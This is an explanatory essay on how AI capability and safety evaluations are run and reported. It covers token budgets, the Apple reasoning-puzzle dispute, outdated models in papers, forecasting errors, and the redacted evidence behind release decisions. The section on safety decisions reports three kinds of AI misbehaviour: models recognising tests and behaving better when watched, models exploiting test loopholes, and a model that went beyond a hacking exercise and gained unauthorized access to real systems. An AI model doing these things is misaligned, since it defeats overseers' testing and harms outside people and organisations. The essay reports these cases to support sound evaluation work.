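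AISI had earlier estimated, using the smaller budget, that the horizon doubles every 4.7 months. A sevenfold difference is log₂ 7 ≈ 2.8 doublings, so the small budget made the leading models look about 13 months less advanced. A small budget affects the longest tasks most, because they take the most tokens. In one simulated network attack, which would take an expert about 20 hours, no model succeeded with fewer than 30 million tokens. The budget also changes how fast AI seems to be improving, because newer models make better use of extra tokens. For models released over the past year, the trend was about 60% steeper with the large budget than with the small one.

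Extra effort doesn't always help, though. On HealthBench, which grades answers to medical questions using doctors' criteria, every model stopped improving within the usual token budget. AISI thinks more tokens help most when a model can check its own work, for example by running code. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) cites a study of 62,808 test results in which the scaffold had little effect on measured safety once the question format was the same.

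### The dispute over Apple's puzzles

The best-known argument over whether a failure was real began in June 2025, when Parshin Shojaee and colleagues at Apple published *The Illusion of Thinking*. They tested reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before answering, on four puzzles that could be made gradually harder. In Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. In River Crossing, pairs of people cross in a small boat under rules about who may be together. In the other two, the player swaps rows of checkers or rearranges stacks of blocks. A simulator checked every move.

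On the easiest puzzles, ordinary models did at least as well as reasoning models. On harder ones the reasoning models did better, but beyond a certain puzzle size both kinds failed completely. As the puzzles approached that size, the reasoning models began to write less reasoning, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the algorithm for Tower of Hanoi did not help. Shojaee and colleagues concluded that the models had reached fundamental limits on general reasoning.

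*The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply by Alex Lawsen with Anthropic's Claude Opus as a listed co-author, made two main objections. The first was that Apple's team had asked for the complete list of moves in Tower of Hanoi, which would exceed the models' output limit. The puzzle takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves with n disks, or 32,767 for 15 disks. Some models wrote that they were cutting the list short, and when Lawsen asked for a short program to print the moves instead, models wrote one that worked. The second objection was that Apple's team had included River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs and a boat that holds only three people, which have no solution, and had counted the models' answers as failures.

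The objection about River Crossing is correct, but it doesn't explain the failures on smaller versions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet failed the three-pair version, which takes 11 moves, although it was nearly perfect on a Tower of Hanoi puzzle that takes 31.

The output limit of 64,000 tokens also explains less than it seems to, because accuracy had already collapsed by about ten disks. At about ten tokens a move, the list of moves takes some 10,000 tokens for ten disks and 41,000 for 12. It would stop fitting at 13 disks, or slightly earlier if the model also reasons at length. Lawsen later called the reply a joke that had gone viral and acknowledged that it contained mistakes.

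A better explanation for much of the collapse is that a long list gives a model many chances to slip. If it gets each move right with probability p, and its errors are independent, its chance of getting the whole list right is

p^(2ⁿ − 1).

At p = 0.999, the chance of a perfect solution is 88% for seven disks, 36% for ten and under 2% for 12. The score would collapse even though the model was equally accurate at every step. Defenders of Apple's paper, such as the psychologist Gary Marcus, replied that people expect a machine to carry out a long routine procedure more reliably than a human would. This is a fair complaint about reliability, but it is different from claiming that the models cannot reason.

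In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Iñaki Dellibarda Varela and colleagues repeated the two disputed puzzles. Models solved River Crossing with more than 100 pairs when they were given only solvable versions. In Tower of Hanoi, models still struggled at around eight disks even when they could work through the puzzle a few moves at a time, so the output limit did not fully explain their difficulty.

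By METR's definitions, cutting the list short is a spurious failure, and the errors at eight disks look like a real failure. METR calls it a trade-off when a model works through logic by hand although a program would do. Apple's team gave the models no way to run code, so the results are evidence of how well those models reason in text, and much weaker evidence of what someone could do with an ordinary coding agent.

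### How far papers lag behind the best models

Apple's team at least tested recent models, which many academic papers do not. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) searched a database of scholarly work for papers about language models from January 2022 to April 2026 and found 112,303 candidates. They kept 18,574 that reported a numerical result for a named model on a practical task, in fields such as medicine, law, education and programming. They used a DeepSeek model to extract the details from each title and abstract, and from the full text of 4,766 papers, and checked a sample of its work.

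They measured each paper's gap with Epoch AI's capability index, which combines many benchmarks and puts Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. The gap is the index score of the best model publicly available at the time of the test, minus the score of the best model in the paper. For example, a paper that tested only GPT-3.5 when GPT-4 was the best model available has a gap of 12.63 points.

The median gap was 10.45 points among the 12,668 papers for which it could be calculated, or about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The best available model improved by about 12.5 points a year over the period, so the median paper was about ten months behind. The gap grew by 4.07 points a year.

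These figures depend heavily on when the researchers ran their tests, and only 18.4% of the full texts state a date. For the other papers, Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing took place 180 days before publication, or on the model's release date if that was later. If the real date was earlier, this method compares the paper with models that did not yet exist. Among the 746 papers with a stated date and an index score, the median gap was only 3.52 points, or three to four months of progress.

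The assumed dates may therefore be too late. Moving them back to 365 days before publication lowers the overall median to 3.83 points, close to the figure for papers with stated dates. But papers that state a date may also differ from the rest in other ways. Medical papers state one far more often than programming papers (28% against 5%), and researchers who record the date may choose their models more carefully. Applying the 180-day rule to the same 746 papers would show how much of the difference comes from the rule. The gap grew over time under every assumption about dates that Gringras and Salahshoor tried.

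The gap was larger on the day of publication than when the researchers ran their tests. If all the undated tests took place on the day of publication, the median gap was 14.84 points, a rough measure of how outdated the tested models were when the papers appeared.

Vague model names add to the uncertainty. In 810 of the 8,775 papers from 2025, the best model tested was apparently GPT-3.5 or older, but only 174 of these named such a model. Most of the others gave only the name "ChatGPT", which the main analysis treats as GPT-3.5. When Gringras and Salahshoor instead guessed the version from the date, the overall median fell to 9.01 points.

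An estimated 52.5% of the abstracts draw conclusions about "AI" or language models in general, and the odds of such a conclusion rose by about 23% a year. The DeepSeek model missed about a quarter of these abstracts, so Gringras and Salahshoor corrected its count using 231 papers that both had coded by hand. They sometimes disagreed, and using only one coder's labels would change the estimate to 50.2% or 58.6%.

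A doctor who reads in an abstract that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis" can't tell whether the researchers tested a cheap model without tools. The full text often omits such details too. Only 21.2% of the papers on models that can reason report whether reasoning was switched on, and only 5.6% of those on models that can use tools report whether the model had any. Gringras and Salahshoor propose a checklist, VERSIO-AI, that would have researchers report both.

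The audit includes the caveat that "distance from the frontier is not distance from truth". It did not rerun any of the tests, so nobody knows how many conclusions would change with a better model. One result counts against the simplest version of the argument. If old models led researchers to underrate AI, papers with negative conclusions should have larger gaps than papers with positive ones. The estimated difference was 0.29 points in the opposite direction, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.79 to 0.20. A favourable paper about an old model can still understate what the newest models do, but the audit found no sign that old models explain why some papers are negative.

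### How small losses might multiply

Gringras and Salahshoor also illustrate how several weak choices could combine. They list nine factors that affect a score, including the model's tier, reasoning, tools and scaffold. If each choice lets the system keep 90% of its performance and the effects are independent, it keeps

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39,

or 39%. At 95% each, it keeps 63%.

The real effects are unlikely to be independent. Suppose that reasoning helps a model only when it has tools to test its ideas. Removing either one might lower performance by 10%, but removing both would also lower it by 10%, not the 19% that multiplication predicts. Or suppose that long reasoning and repeated attempts can substitute for each other. Removing one would lower performance only slightly, but removing both might halve it. The true figure could therefore be well above or well below 39%.

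Gringras and Salahshoor's worked example, on SWE-bench Verified, lowers Claude Opus 4.6's score from 80.8% to 9.9% in nine steps. They acknowledge that only three of the steps were measured directly on that benchmark, and that each of the three also switches to an older model. The step for removing tools compares Claude 3.5 Sonnet with GPT-4o. The example shows how far apart the results of a careful test and a careless one could be, but the effect of poor elicitation can't be separated from the effect of using a weaker model.

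They also overstate earlier evidence. In its 2024 experiment, METR found that the largest gain from elicitation was about the same as the gain from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, but they cite the experiment as showing that elicitation matters much more than the model version.

### Forecasts that expected too little

Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of AI forecasts, including his own, with what happened. Superforecasters, people with an excellent record of predicting world events, were among the furthest off, as was the general public. AI experts did better but still expected too little, while the heads of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median estimate for when AI would solve an open mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054.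 In September 2026 OpenAI published an AI solution to the Millennium problem about the equations for how fluids flow.

Another group predicted benchmark results much better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports on 421 people, most with some experience in AI, who made predictions for the end of 2025 about a year in advance.

| Who forecast | What they forecast | Forecast | Outcome |
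|---|---|---|---|
| Todd | FrontierMath (hard mathematics), end of 2026 | 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| Todd | LiveCodeBench Pro (programming), end of 2026 | 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Superforecasters | Annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic, end of 2026 | $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Epoch AI's 421 | FrontierMath, end of 2025 | 40% | 40.7% |
| Epoch AI's 421 | Cybench (hacking), end of 2025 | 62% | 82% |
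| Epoch AI's 421 | SWE-bench Verified, end of 2025 | 88% | 80.9% |
| Epoch AI's 421 | Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, end of 2025 | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |

The 421 respondents were not typical, since most had found the survey through a newsletter or social media account about AI, and half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030. Todd's conclusion that almost everyone expected too little is therefore truer of the wider public and of experts in general than of people who already expected rapid progress.

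Secrecy and poor reporting seem to explain only part of the error. Todd gives two reasons for his own mistakes, and neither is a lack of information. In early 2025 he wasn't sure that a recent acceleration would last, so he often guessed halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also misread how benchmark scores grow. Early on, scores tend to multiply, so a rise from 2% to 4% is as big a step as a rise from 10% to 20%.

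The FrontierMath forecasts support his account. The 421 forecasters correctly expected a score of about 40% by the end of 2025. Todd made his forecast in August 2025, with months of additional public results to go on, but expected only 32% by the end of 2026. His forecast was too low more because he misread the trend than because he lacked good data.

Missing data had a larger effect on the revenue forecasts. The survey gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, based partly on OpenAI's revenue in August 2024, but the correct figure for the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. The median forecast was $16 billion, or about 3.4 times the starting figure. The same growth from the correct figure gives $21.8 billion, which would remove about 40% of the error. Epoch AI, working from the growth rates that forecasters mentioned, puts the corrected forecast at no more than $19.2 billion. Most of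 the error came from forecasters not expecting revenue to grow almost fivefold in a year.

Some people outside the AI companies expected even faster progress than company leaders did, and were too optimistic. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that AI had advanced at about 65% of the pace in their own scenario, a figure they later raised to about 75%. Relying on public evidence therefore did not necessarily lead people to expect too little. This makes the good record of company leaders, who see models before the public does, weaker evidence for opacity as an explanation than it might seem.

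Poor elicitation may still have misled forecasters by distorting the trend. Anyone who extrapolated from AISI's results at the 2.5-million-token budget would have expected slower progress than AISI found at the larger budget. Nobody seems to have measured how often this happened. Researchers could find out by giving some forecasters the standard scores and others the full results at several budgets, then comparing their predictions.

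### What ordinary users get

Testers who try to avoid understating a model can end up overstating what it does for most people. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (AISI researchers McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) gave models 5 to 30 million tokens per attempt and let them submit up to 999 answers. In half of the main runs, it also told the model whether each answer was correct. A hacker gets this kind of feedback because a break-in either works or doesn't, but a patient who asks about a symptom isn't told which answer is correct, and would get less from the same model than its best score suggests.

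McFadyen and colleagues argue that testers need results from both large and small budgets. A large budget shows what a well-funded group could achieve, and a small one shows what people with fewer resources could. For the same reason, a paper that tests a cheap model with default settings can be useful, as long as it discloses this. If most patients use the free version of a chatbot, a health service learns more about their experience from a test of that version than from the best model's record score.

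Even a well-elicited model may do little for the person using it. In a randomized study published in *Nature Medicine* in 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave language models written descriptions of medical problems. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public using the same models identified one in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people using their usual sources. A health service deciding whether to recommend a chatbot needs the lower figure, though a regulator worried about misuse by experts might reasonably look at the higher one.

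The difference between an expensive test and everyday use can also shrink over time. AISI points out that as the price per token falls, many more people will be able to afford token budgets that only well-funded laboratories can afford now. A score obtained with a very large budget may therefore overstate what ordinary users get today but still be a good guide to what they will get later.

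## 2023 to 2026: safety decisions rest on evidence outsiders cannot check

Developers use capability estimates to decide whether a model is safe to release, so overestimating or underestimating what it can do can cause harm. Since 2023 the leading companies have published frameworks describing how they make these decisions. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed that December. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated one in 2025. More than 100 experts contributed to the report, including advisers nominated by over 30 countries and international organisations.

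### From a test score to a release

A typical framework starts with a threshold, an ability that would make a model dangerous, such as giving a novice substantial help with a biological weapon. The developer tests the model for that ability and, if it judges the model to be below the threshold, releases it with ordinary protections. Otherwise, the developer has to add safeguards or hold the model back. OpenAI also uses benchmark scores in decisions under its Preparedness Framework, and warns that flawed tests can misrepresent the case for a model's safety.

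In 2025 several companies could not rule out through testing that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they released them with extra safeguards. The decision to release then depends on whether the safeguards work, which outsiders can rarely check either. *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (Constantin, 2026) describes a case from Anthropic's risk report. For eleven months, filters meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on conversations with about 50,000 contractors. When Anthropic searched those conversations, it flagged 1,197 as high-risk, though all but 62 came from its own teams or from deliberate safety testing. Until Anthropic disclosed the gap and downgraded a safety verdict it had published in February, outsiders had no way to know that the verdict was too favourable.

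A developer that wrongly judges a dangerous model safe may release it, and if it has published the weights, it can't take them back. A false alarm keeps a useful model from people such as the programmers who would use it to find security holes. It also reduces trust in later warnings. Critics thought OpenAI had exaggerated the danger of GPT-2, and anyone who remembers that may discount a better-founded warning. Governments have a similar problem, which Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". If they act too early, they may entrench measures that don't work, and if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to serious harm.

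A simple calculation shows how the two costs set the standard of proof. Let q be the probability that the model is dangerous, L the harm from releasing a dangerous model and C the loss from withholding a safe one. Releasing the model has the lower expected cost when

qL < (1 − q)C, which means q < C/(C + L).

If the harm from releasing a dangerous model would be 99 times the loss from withholding a safe one, the developer should release the model only if the probability that it is dangerous is below 1%. The developer may accept a higher risk, because it bears most of the loss from withholding a model, while much of the harm from a dangerous one would fall on other people. Outsiders therefore have reason to want to see the evidence even if they think the developer is honest.

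### What 20 failed attempts prove

Suppose a model succeeds at a harmful task in 2% of attempts. If a tester makes 20 independent attempts, the chance of seeing no success is

0.98²⁰ ≈ 0.67,

or about two in three. If someone makes 100 attempts after the release, the chance of at least one success is

1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87.

So the tester will probably find nothing, and a persistent user will probably succeed.

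A tester who sees no successes in 20 attempts can still put an upper limit on the success rate. The usual 95% limit is the rate p at which 20 failures in a row would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)²⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) ≈ 0.14.

The test is therefore compatible with a success rate of up to about 14%. Lowering that limit to 2% would take 149 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% would take about 3,000.

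The test should also change the developer's estimate of the risk only slightly. Suppose that before the test, the developer thinks there is a 10% chance that the model has the 2% success rate that would make it dangerous, and a 90% chance that it can't do the task at all. After 20 failures, the 10% falls only to 6.9%, still far above the 1% standard. The developer would need 119 failures in a row to meet that standard.

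The 14% limit also applies only to the configuration tested. Because of the elicitation gap, someone with a better scaffold or a larger token budget might succeed much more often. The 87% figure, however, applies only if attempts are easy to make and the user can recognize a success. These conditions are realistic for some attacks on software but much less so for a weapon, because a novice may be unable to tell a working answer from a faulty one without testing it in a laboratory.

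With the most capable models, testers can also run out of tasks that are hard enough. In June, METR (2026) ran Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's evaluations, and METR could not use these tasks to set an upper limit on its abilities. METR still judged that Mythos 5 probably could not fully and reliably automate leading research projects lasting several weeks, but METR needed background trends and some information from Anthropic to interpret the results.

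For the next version, Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) relied mainly on information from Anthropic: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with a member of staff. It ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, though METR approved the final text. An evaluator in this position can judge whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion, but is much less able to check that the evidence is accurate.

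### Models that recognize a test

Bengio and colleagues conclude that reliable testing before release has become harder. Models now more commonly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in the tests, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected. AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026), the report's press release, adds that some models can change their behaviour depending on whether they are being tested.

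More testing doesn't solve this problem. Suppose a model would do something harmful in 10% of real uses, but recognizes 80% of tests and behaves well in those. Testers will see harmful behaviour in 0.2 × 10% = 2% of their runs. With 20 runs they will probably see none. With 10,000 runs they will get a precise estimate of 2%, a fifth of the true rate. An outsider who reran the same test would also get 2%, so reproducing the result would not reveal the error.

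These numbers are invented, and Bengio and colleagues are warning about what tests could miss, which is hard to count. But developers take the possibility seriously. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that models may recognize tests more often, and be better at acting covertly, than Anthropic believes.

### Are the most important claims the least reproducible?

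*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that AI safety suffers from an "evidential inversion", in which the most consequential claims are often the least reproducible. The paper focuses on published claims that a leading model is below a threshold, adequately safeguarded or fit for release. A benchmark score only describes what a model did. To call a model safe enough, a developer must also judge how much risk is acceptable, and outsiders need to see how it made that judgement.

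The paper rates five types of claim, including red-team summaries, which report what happened when experts tried to get dangerous help from a model.

| Type of claim | Consequence | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|
| Standard machine-learning result, such as accuracy on ImageNet | Low to moderate | High: code, weights and a fixed test set |
| Score on a capability benchmark | Moderate | Moderate: questions often public |
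| Safety test, such as the share of harmful requests refused | High | Low: only a summary figure |
| Red-team summary | Very high | Minimal: a description without the test procedure |
| Overall verdict on a model's risk to society | Shapes government policy | Near zero: no method that readers can trace |

The ratings are Vishwarupe and colleagues' own judgements. The researchers say they drew on two indexes of company transparency, but they don't count any claims or explain how they scored them. Those indexes score companies, so they can't show that one type of claim is less reproducible than another. The Foundation Model Transparency Index also suggests that the contrast is less sharp than the table implies. Only two of its 13 companies released the code and prompts for their capability tests, so outsiders usually can't reproduce a developer's ordinary benchmark scores either.

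Some of the paper's details are also doubtful. Its example of withheld prompts is a claim about HarmBench, a safety benchmark whose prompts are public. And "near zero" is too harsh for at least one overall verdict, though Anthropic published that verdict in August, after the paper came out. Anthropic's report divides its case about misalignment (models pursuing aims their developer did not intend) into eight numbered claims with supporting arguments, so readers can trace the reasoning even though they can't check much of the evidence.

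Vishwarupe and colleagues also say that in most of machine learning, disclosure norms get stronger as claims become more consequential. Google's breast-cancer system is a counterexample, since its developers withheld the code even though their claim mattered far more than a one-point gain on ImageNet. Secrecy may depend more on whether a company owns the system than on what is at stake. Someone could test this by sampling more and less consequential claims from one year's system cards, the reports that developers publish with their models, and checking which materials came with each claim. Claims by companies and universities would need to be counted separately.

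Still, the general pattern is plausible, and part of it is deliberate. Nobody should publish the full materials for a test of whether a model can help make a weapon. Vishwarupe and colleagues accept this, and propose a three-tier disclosure scheme in which such material would go to confidential reviewers.

Their argument is weaker where they treat reproducibility as the cure for invalid tests. They cite Chouldechova and colleagues, who found that reported differences in the success rates of attacks on different models often come from measurement choices. Publishing the prompts and scoring rules would help others notice this problem, but it would not make the comparison valid.

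### What government testers add

Government institutes already check some safety claims in private. When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, Britain's AISI published its own evaluation of the model's hacking ability. Vishwarupe and colleagues consider this release the most cooperative disclosure available, but they object that Anthropic redacted key parts of its risk report and that outsiders still could not reproduce the safety claims.

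The public cannot check the evidence behind these safety decisions, but the problem is much smaller if we count outside tests such as AISI's. A single AISI result, as an independent replication, may be worth more than a public set of prompts that nobody uses.

Readers then have to trust the institute. One reason to trust it is that AISI has published results awkward for both a developer and itself. In August 2026 it reported that Claude Mythos 5 had gone beyond the scope of a hacking exercise and affected real people and organisations. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), this happened in nine of 43 runs. AISI had deliberately allowed internet access, as was then its standard practice, but has since stopped.

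If AISI had stopped after five runs, it would have had about a 30% chance of seeing none of this behaviour. Even with all 43 runs, the 95% confidence interval for the rate is about 11% to 35%. That rate is for a version of the model without the safeguards that Anthropic puts on its general releases.

### METR's review of a "low" risk

METR's work on Anthropic's August report, which covers the company's models up to 15 July 2026, provides the clearest evidence that disclosure can change an estimate. In the report, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from "very low" to "low". It supports the "low" estimate by arguing that the models are not very good at acting covertly, that they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if they were.

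Outsiders can find possible weaknesses in this case from its structure alone. For example, Anthropic claims that a model is "very unlikely" to have severe, undetected misalignment that affects its behaviour everywhere. It gives four lines of evidence, and says that each makes such misalignment only "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they can justify "very unlikely" only if they are unlikely to fail for the same reason. But two of them, experience with earlier models and an assessment of the current ones, could both be wrong if models can recognize tests.

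Three METR researchers read the internal version of Anthropic's risk report for *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave less weight to the safeguards and the alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk.

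This makes the "low" verdict less durable than it sounds, because limited capability is the only reason for reassurance that weakens as models improve. METR (2026) already noted in its June progress report that AI agents could recreate complex programs without seeing the original code, a job that would take people weeks.

The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had left out of the public one. These led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would therefore have trusted the monitoring too much, but would still have reached the same overall conclusion as METR.

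This is only one review. METR describes it as relatively lightweight, and it relied solely on the internal report. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but made no redactions. METR made minor changes after Anthropic commented and says its conclusions did not change.

Other reviews show that the importance of private evidence varies widely. In May, METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's February claim that its models posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR agreed, but only because of evidence outside Anthropic's report, such as METR's own tests. It would probably have disagreed based on the report alone. Anthropic had relied partly on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no".

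By contrast, METR saw an unredacted version of Anthropic's report for its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), which found that the evidence was generally represented clearly. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) covers Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and states that no redacted information was important to its conclusions except where noted.

Preparing for an outside review can uncover evidence that a company missed. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorized access to real systems during tests. It had searched about 141,000 transcripts but missed some that it should have included. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that staff noticed the missing transcripts in August, while collecting material for METR, and found a fourth incident in them.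 Anthropic then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. In an investigation of a hacking incident that involved OpenAI's agents, the independent investigators made major findings only after OpenAI gave them more complete data, according to the newsletter *Agent Risks and Oversight* (2026).

### A speed-up of about two

Anthropic's frameworks also have a threshold for models that greatly speed up AI research, because faster research would leave less time to notice and fix dangerous behaviour. In August the company said publicly that AI had sped up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this statement with the private report, in which Anthropic's central estimate was just under two. The company thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said a factor above two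 was plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of Anthropic's leading indicators.

The public wording, "not yet by a factor of 2", was accurate but left out how close the estimate was to two, so a reader could reasonably have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the July models posed little catastrophic risk, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. Anthropic wrote in its August report that it had updated this threshold and the one for biological and chemical weapons since the previous report, so verdicts from different reports may not be comparable.

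METR then spent eleven weeks inside Anthropic, until late October, studying internal data and interviewing staff. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though they would not have been surprised if it were 1.3 or 3 times as fast. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes the published calculations. The main one, based on a combined benchmark score, gives a speedup of 1.9 times, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable assumptions give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4.

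From these figures alone, a reader could believe that progress had hardly changed or that it had nearly tripled. METR had better evidence, but its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could list the kinds of evidence it had seen, such as estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, but could not show the evidence itself. It acknowledges that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so other experts who saw it might disagree with METR.

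The part that METR could publish still led many readers to expect faster progress, according to Mowshowitz (2026) in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on the assessment. Mowshowitz says that scores for unreleased models helped raise the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to 1.9, and that someone who saw only the public models could argue that progress had jumped once and then continued at its old pace. This is one commentator's impression of the reaction, but the case is a plausible example of secrecy leading outsiders to underestimate AI, whereas the withheld monitoring examples had made Anthropic's precautions look better than they were.

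### Anthropic's reasons, and its critics

Anthropic says its redactions in the November assessment were "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety framework, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could show other laboratories how to go faster. There is also a safety argument for withholding them, because publishing methods that help competitors speed up would work against the industry slowdown that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in September.

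This reasoning applies better to training methods than to the withheld monitoring examples, which would hardly help a competitor build a stronger model. But the examples might help someone exploit a weakness, which would be a good reason to show them only to a trusted reviewer, as Anthropic did.

Anthropic can also point out that it has given outsiders unusual access. In its policy, the company promises to publish risk reports with as few redactions as possible and to give external reviewers private versions. In September, Amodei committed the company to giving outside evaluators such as METR ongoing access like an employee's. He compared these evaluators to the supervisors regulators sometimes place inside banks.

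Gyges (2026) rejects the comparison in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, arguing that METR has too few staff and is too close to the company, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority METR has, whereas a bank can't dismiss its regulator. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works in a shared research centre that hosts some of those employees. One member of the team that studied Anthropic had declined a job offer from the company, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work. METR took no payment for the assessment, but notes that criticizing redactions could affect its future access.

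METR has called Anthropic's evidence inadequate at least twice in 2026, and has told readers that the redactions leave them relying too much on METR's judgement. This published criticism is hard to reconcile with the idea that METR simply approves what Anthropic does. Gyges's argument about authority is stronger. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divides its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer, but Anthropic dropped that part of the study midway, before METR had reached a conclusion.

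## Since 2024: rules proposed for disclosure and outside checking

Since 2024, researchers have proposed detailed rules for making AI results easier to check, and a few companies have given outside evaluators access. Almost nobody has measured whether these rules make results more reliable, so much of the case for them comes from other sciences.

### Registering the final comparison

Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams want AI conferences to require preregistration. This would stop a team from trying 20 configurations and publishing the best one as if it were the only one. They acknowledge that researchers in other fields say preregistration is stressful and lengthens projects, though those researchers still recommend it.

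Much AI research is exploratory engineering, and a team has good reason not to register the exploration, but it can still register the final comparison. A team trying to train a better model may go through dozens of ideas, each suggested by the failure of the last, and have no hypothesis to register until it has nearly finished. By then it knows what it wants to claim, and can commit to a baseline, an equal amount of tuning for both methods, a number of seeds and a test set.

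Preregistration is harder to enforce in AI research than in medicine. A medical researcher can't secretly treat 1,000 patients before registering a trial, but a programmer can run a benchmark, look at the score and then register a prediction that matches it. Preregistration therefore protects better against self-deception than against dishonesty, unless someone else holds the test data until the plan is public.

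Preregistration can work for surveys of the literature. Gringras and Salahshoor preregistered their audit of outdated models, including the hypothesis that papers with negative conclusions would have larger gaps. The data did not support that hypothesis, and the registration would have made it hard to omit the result unnoticed. There is much less evidence on whether preregistration works for new training methods. NeurIPS hosted preregistration workshops in 2020 and 2021, but they attracted few papers compared with the main conference, so the argument still relies on evidence from psychology and medicine.

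Mason-Williams and Mason-Williams also ask for larger samples. They point out that most AI experiments need no human volunteers, and suggest that governments give researchers time on public computing centres. This would help with small models, where 10 or 20 training runs are affordable. But one full benchmark run with a leading agent can cost thousands of dollars, and testers are running out of tasks that are hard enough for these agents.

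Their third proposal is to publish more negative results, for example through workshops like one at NeurIPS that invited researchers to debunk common beliefs about deep learning. This would correct the bias towards success that McGreivy and Hakim found in research on fluid equations. But a negative result is hard to interpret when an old model or a missing tool may have caused it. Publishing more failures without reporting the configurations tested could make people underestimate AI even more.

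### Two counts for a close race

Better statistics would cost much less. For two models, A and B, tested on the same tasks, Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* gives the standard error of the difference between their scores as

SE = √(SE_A² + SE_B² − 2ρ × SE_A × SE_B),

where ρ is the correlation between their results across the tasks. Readers seldom know ρ, but they can do without it if the tester publishes two counts: the number of tasks that only A solved, a, and the number that only B solved, b. On n tasks, A's lead is (a − b)/n, and its standard error is

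√(a + b − (a − b)²/n) / n.

Suppose that A solves 410 of 500 tasks and B solves 400, a lead of 2 percentage points. Whether the lead is significant depends on how many tasks only one of them solved, which the published scores don't show. If A alone solved 12 tasks and B alone solved two, the standard error is about 0.7 points and the lead is significant. If A alone solved 50 and B alone solved 40, the standard error is about 1.9 points and the lead could easily be due to chance.

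This remedy is arithmetic, so it doesn't depend on an analogy with other sciences. It also needs no extra runs, since the tester already has each model's result on each task. But it accounts only for chance, so a narrow error bar on a benchmark full of broken tasks may make readers too confident in the score.

### One score, rewritten

Several reporting standards are meant to supply the other missing information. STREAM, which McCaslin and colleagues proposed in 2025, covers developers' reports on tests of dangerous capabilities, starting with chemical and biological ones. It is meant to let outside experts judge how rigorous a test was. The strongest objection is that a developer can describe a weak test clearly. STREAM may also conflict with security, because disclosing some details of these tests could help an attacker.

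Gringras and Salahshoor's 13-item checklist, VERSIO-AI, is for studies that test an existing model on a practical task such as diagnosis. Medical journals already have standards for clinical trials and prediction models that involve AI, but these don't cover such studies. The example abstract about clinical diagnosis omits the qualification "GPT-4o mini, reasoning off, no tools, no web search".

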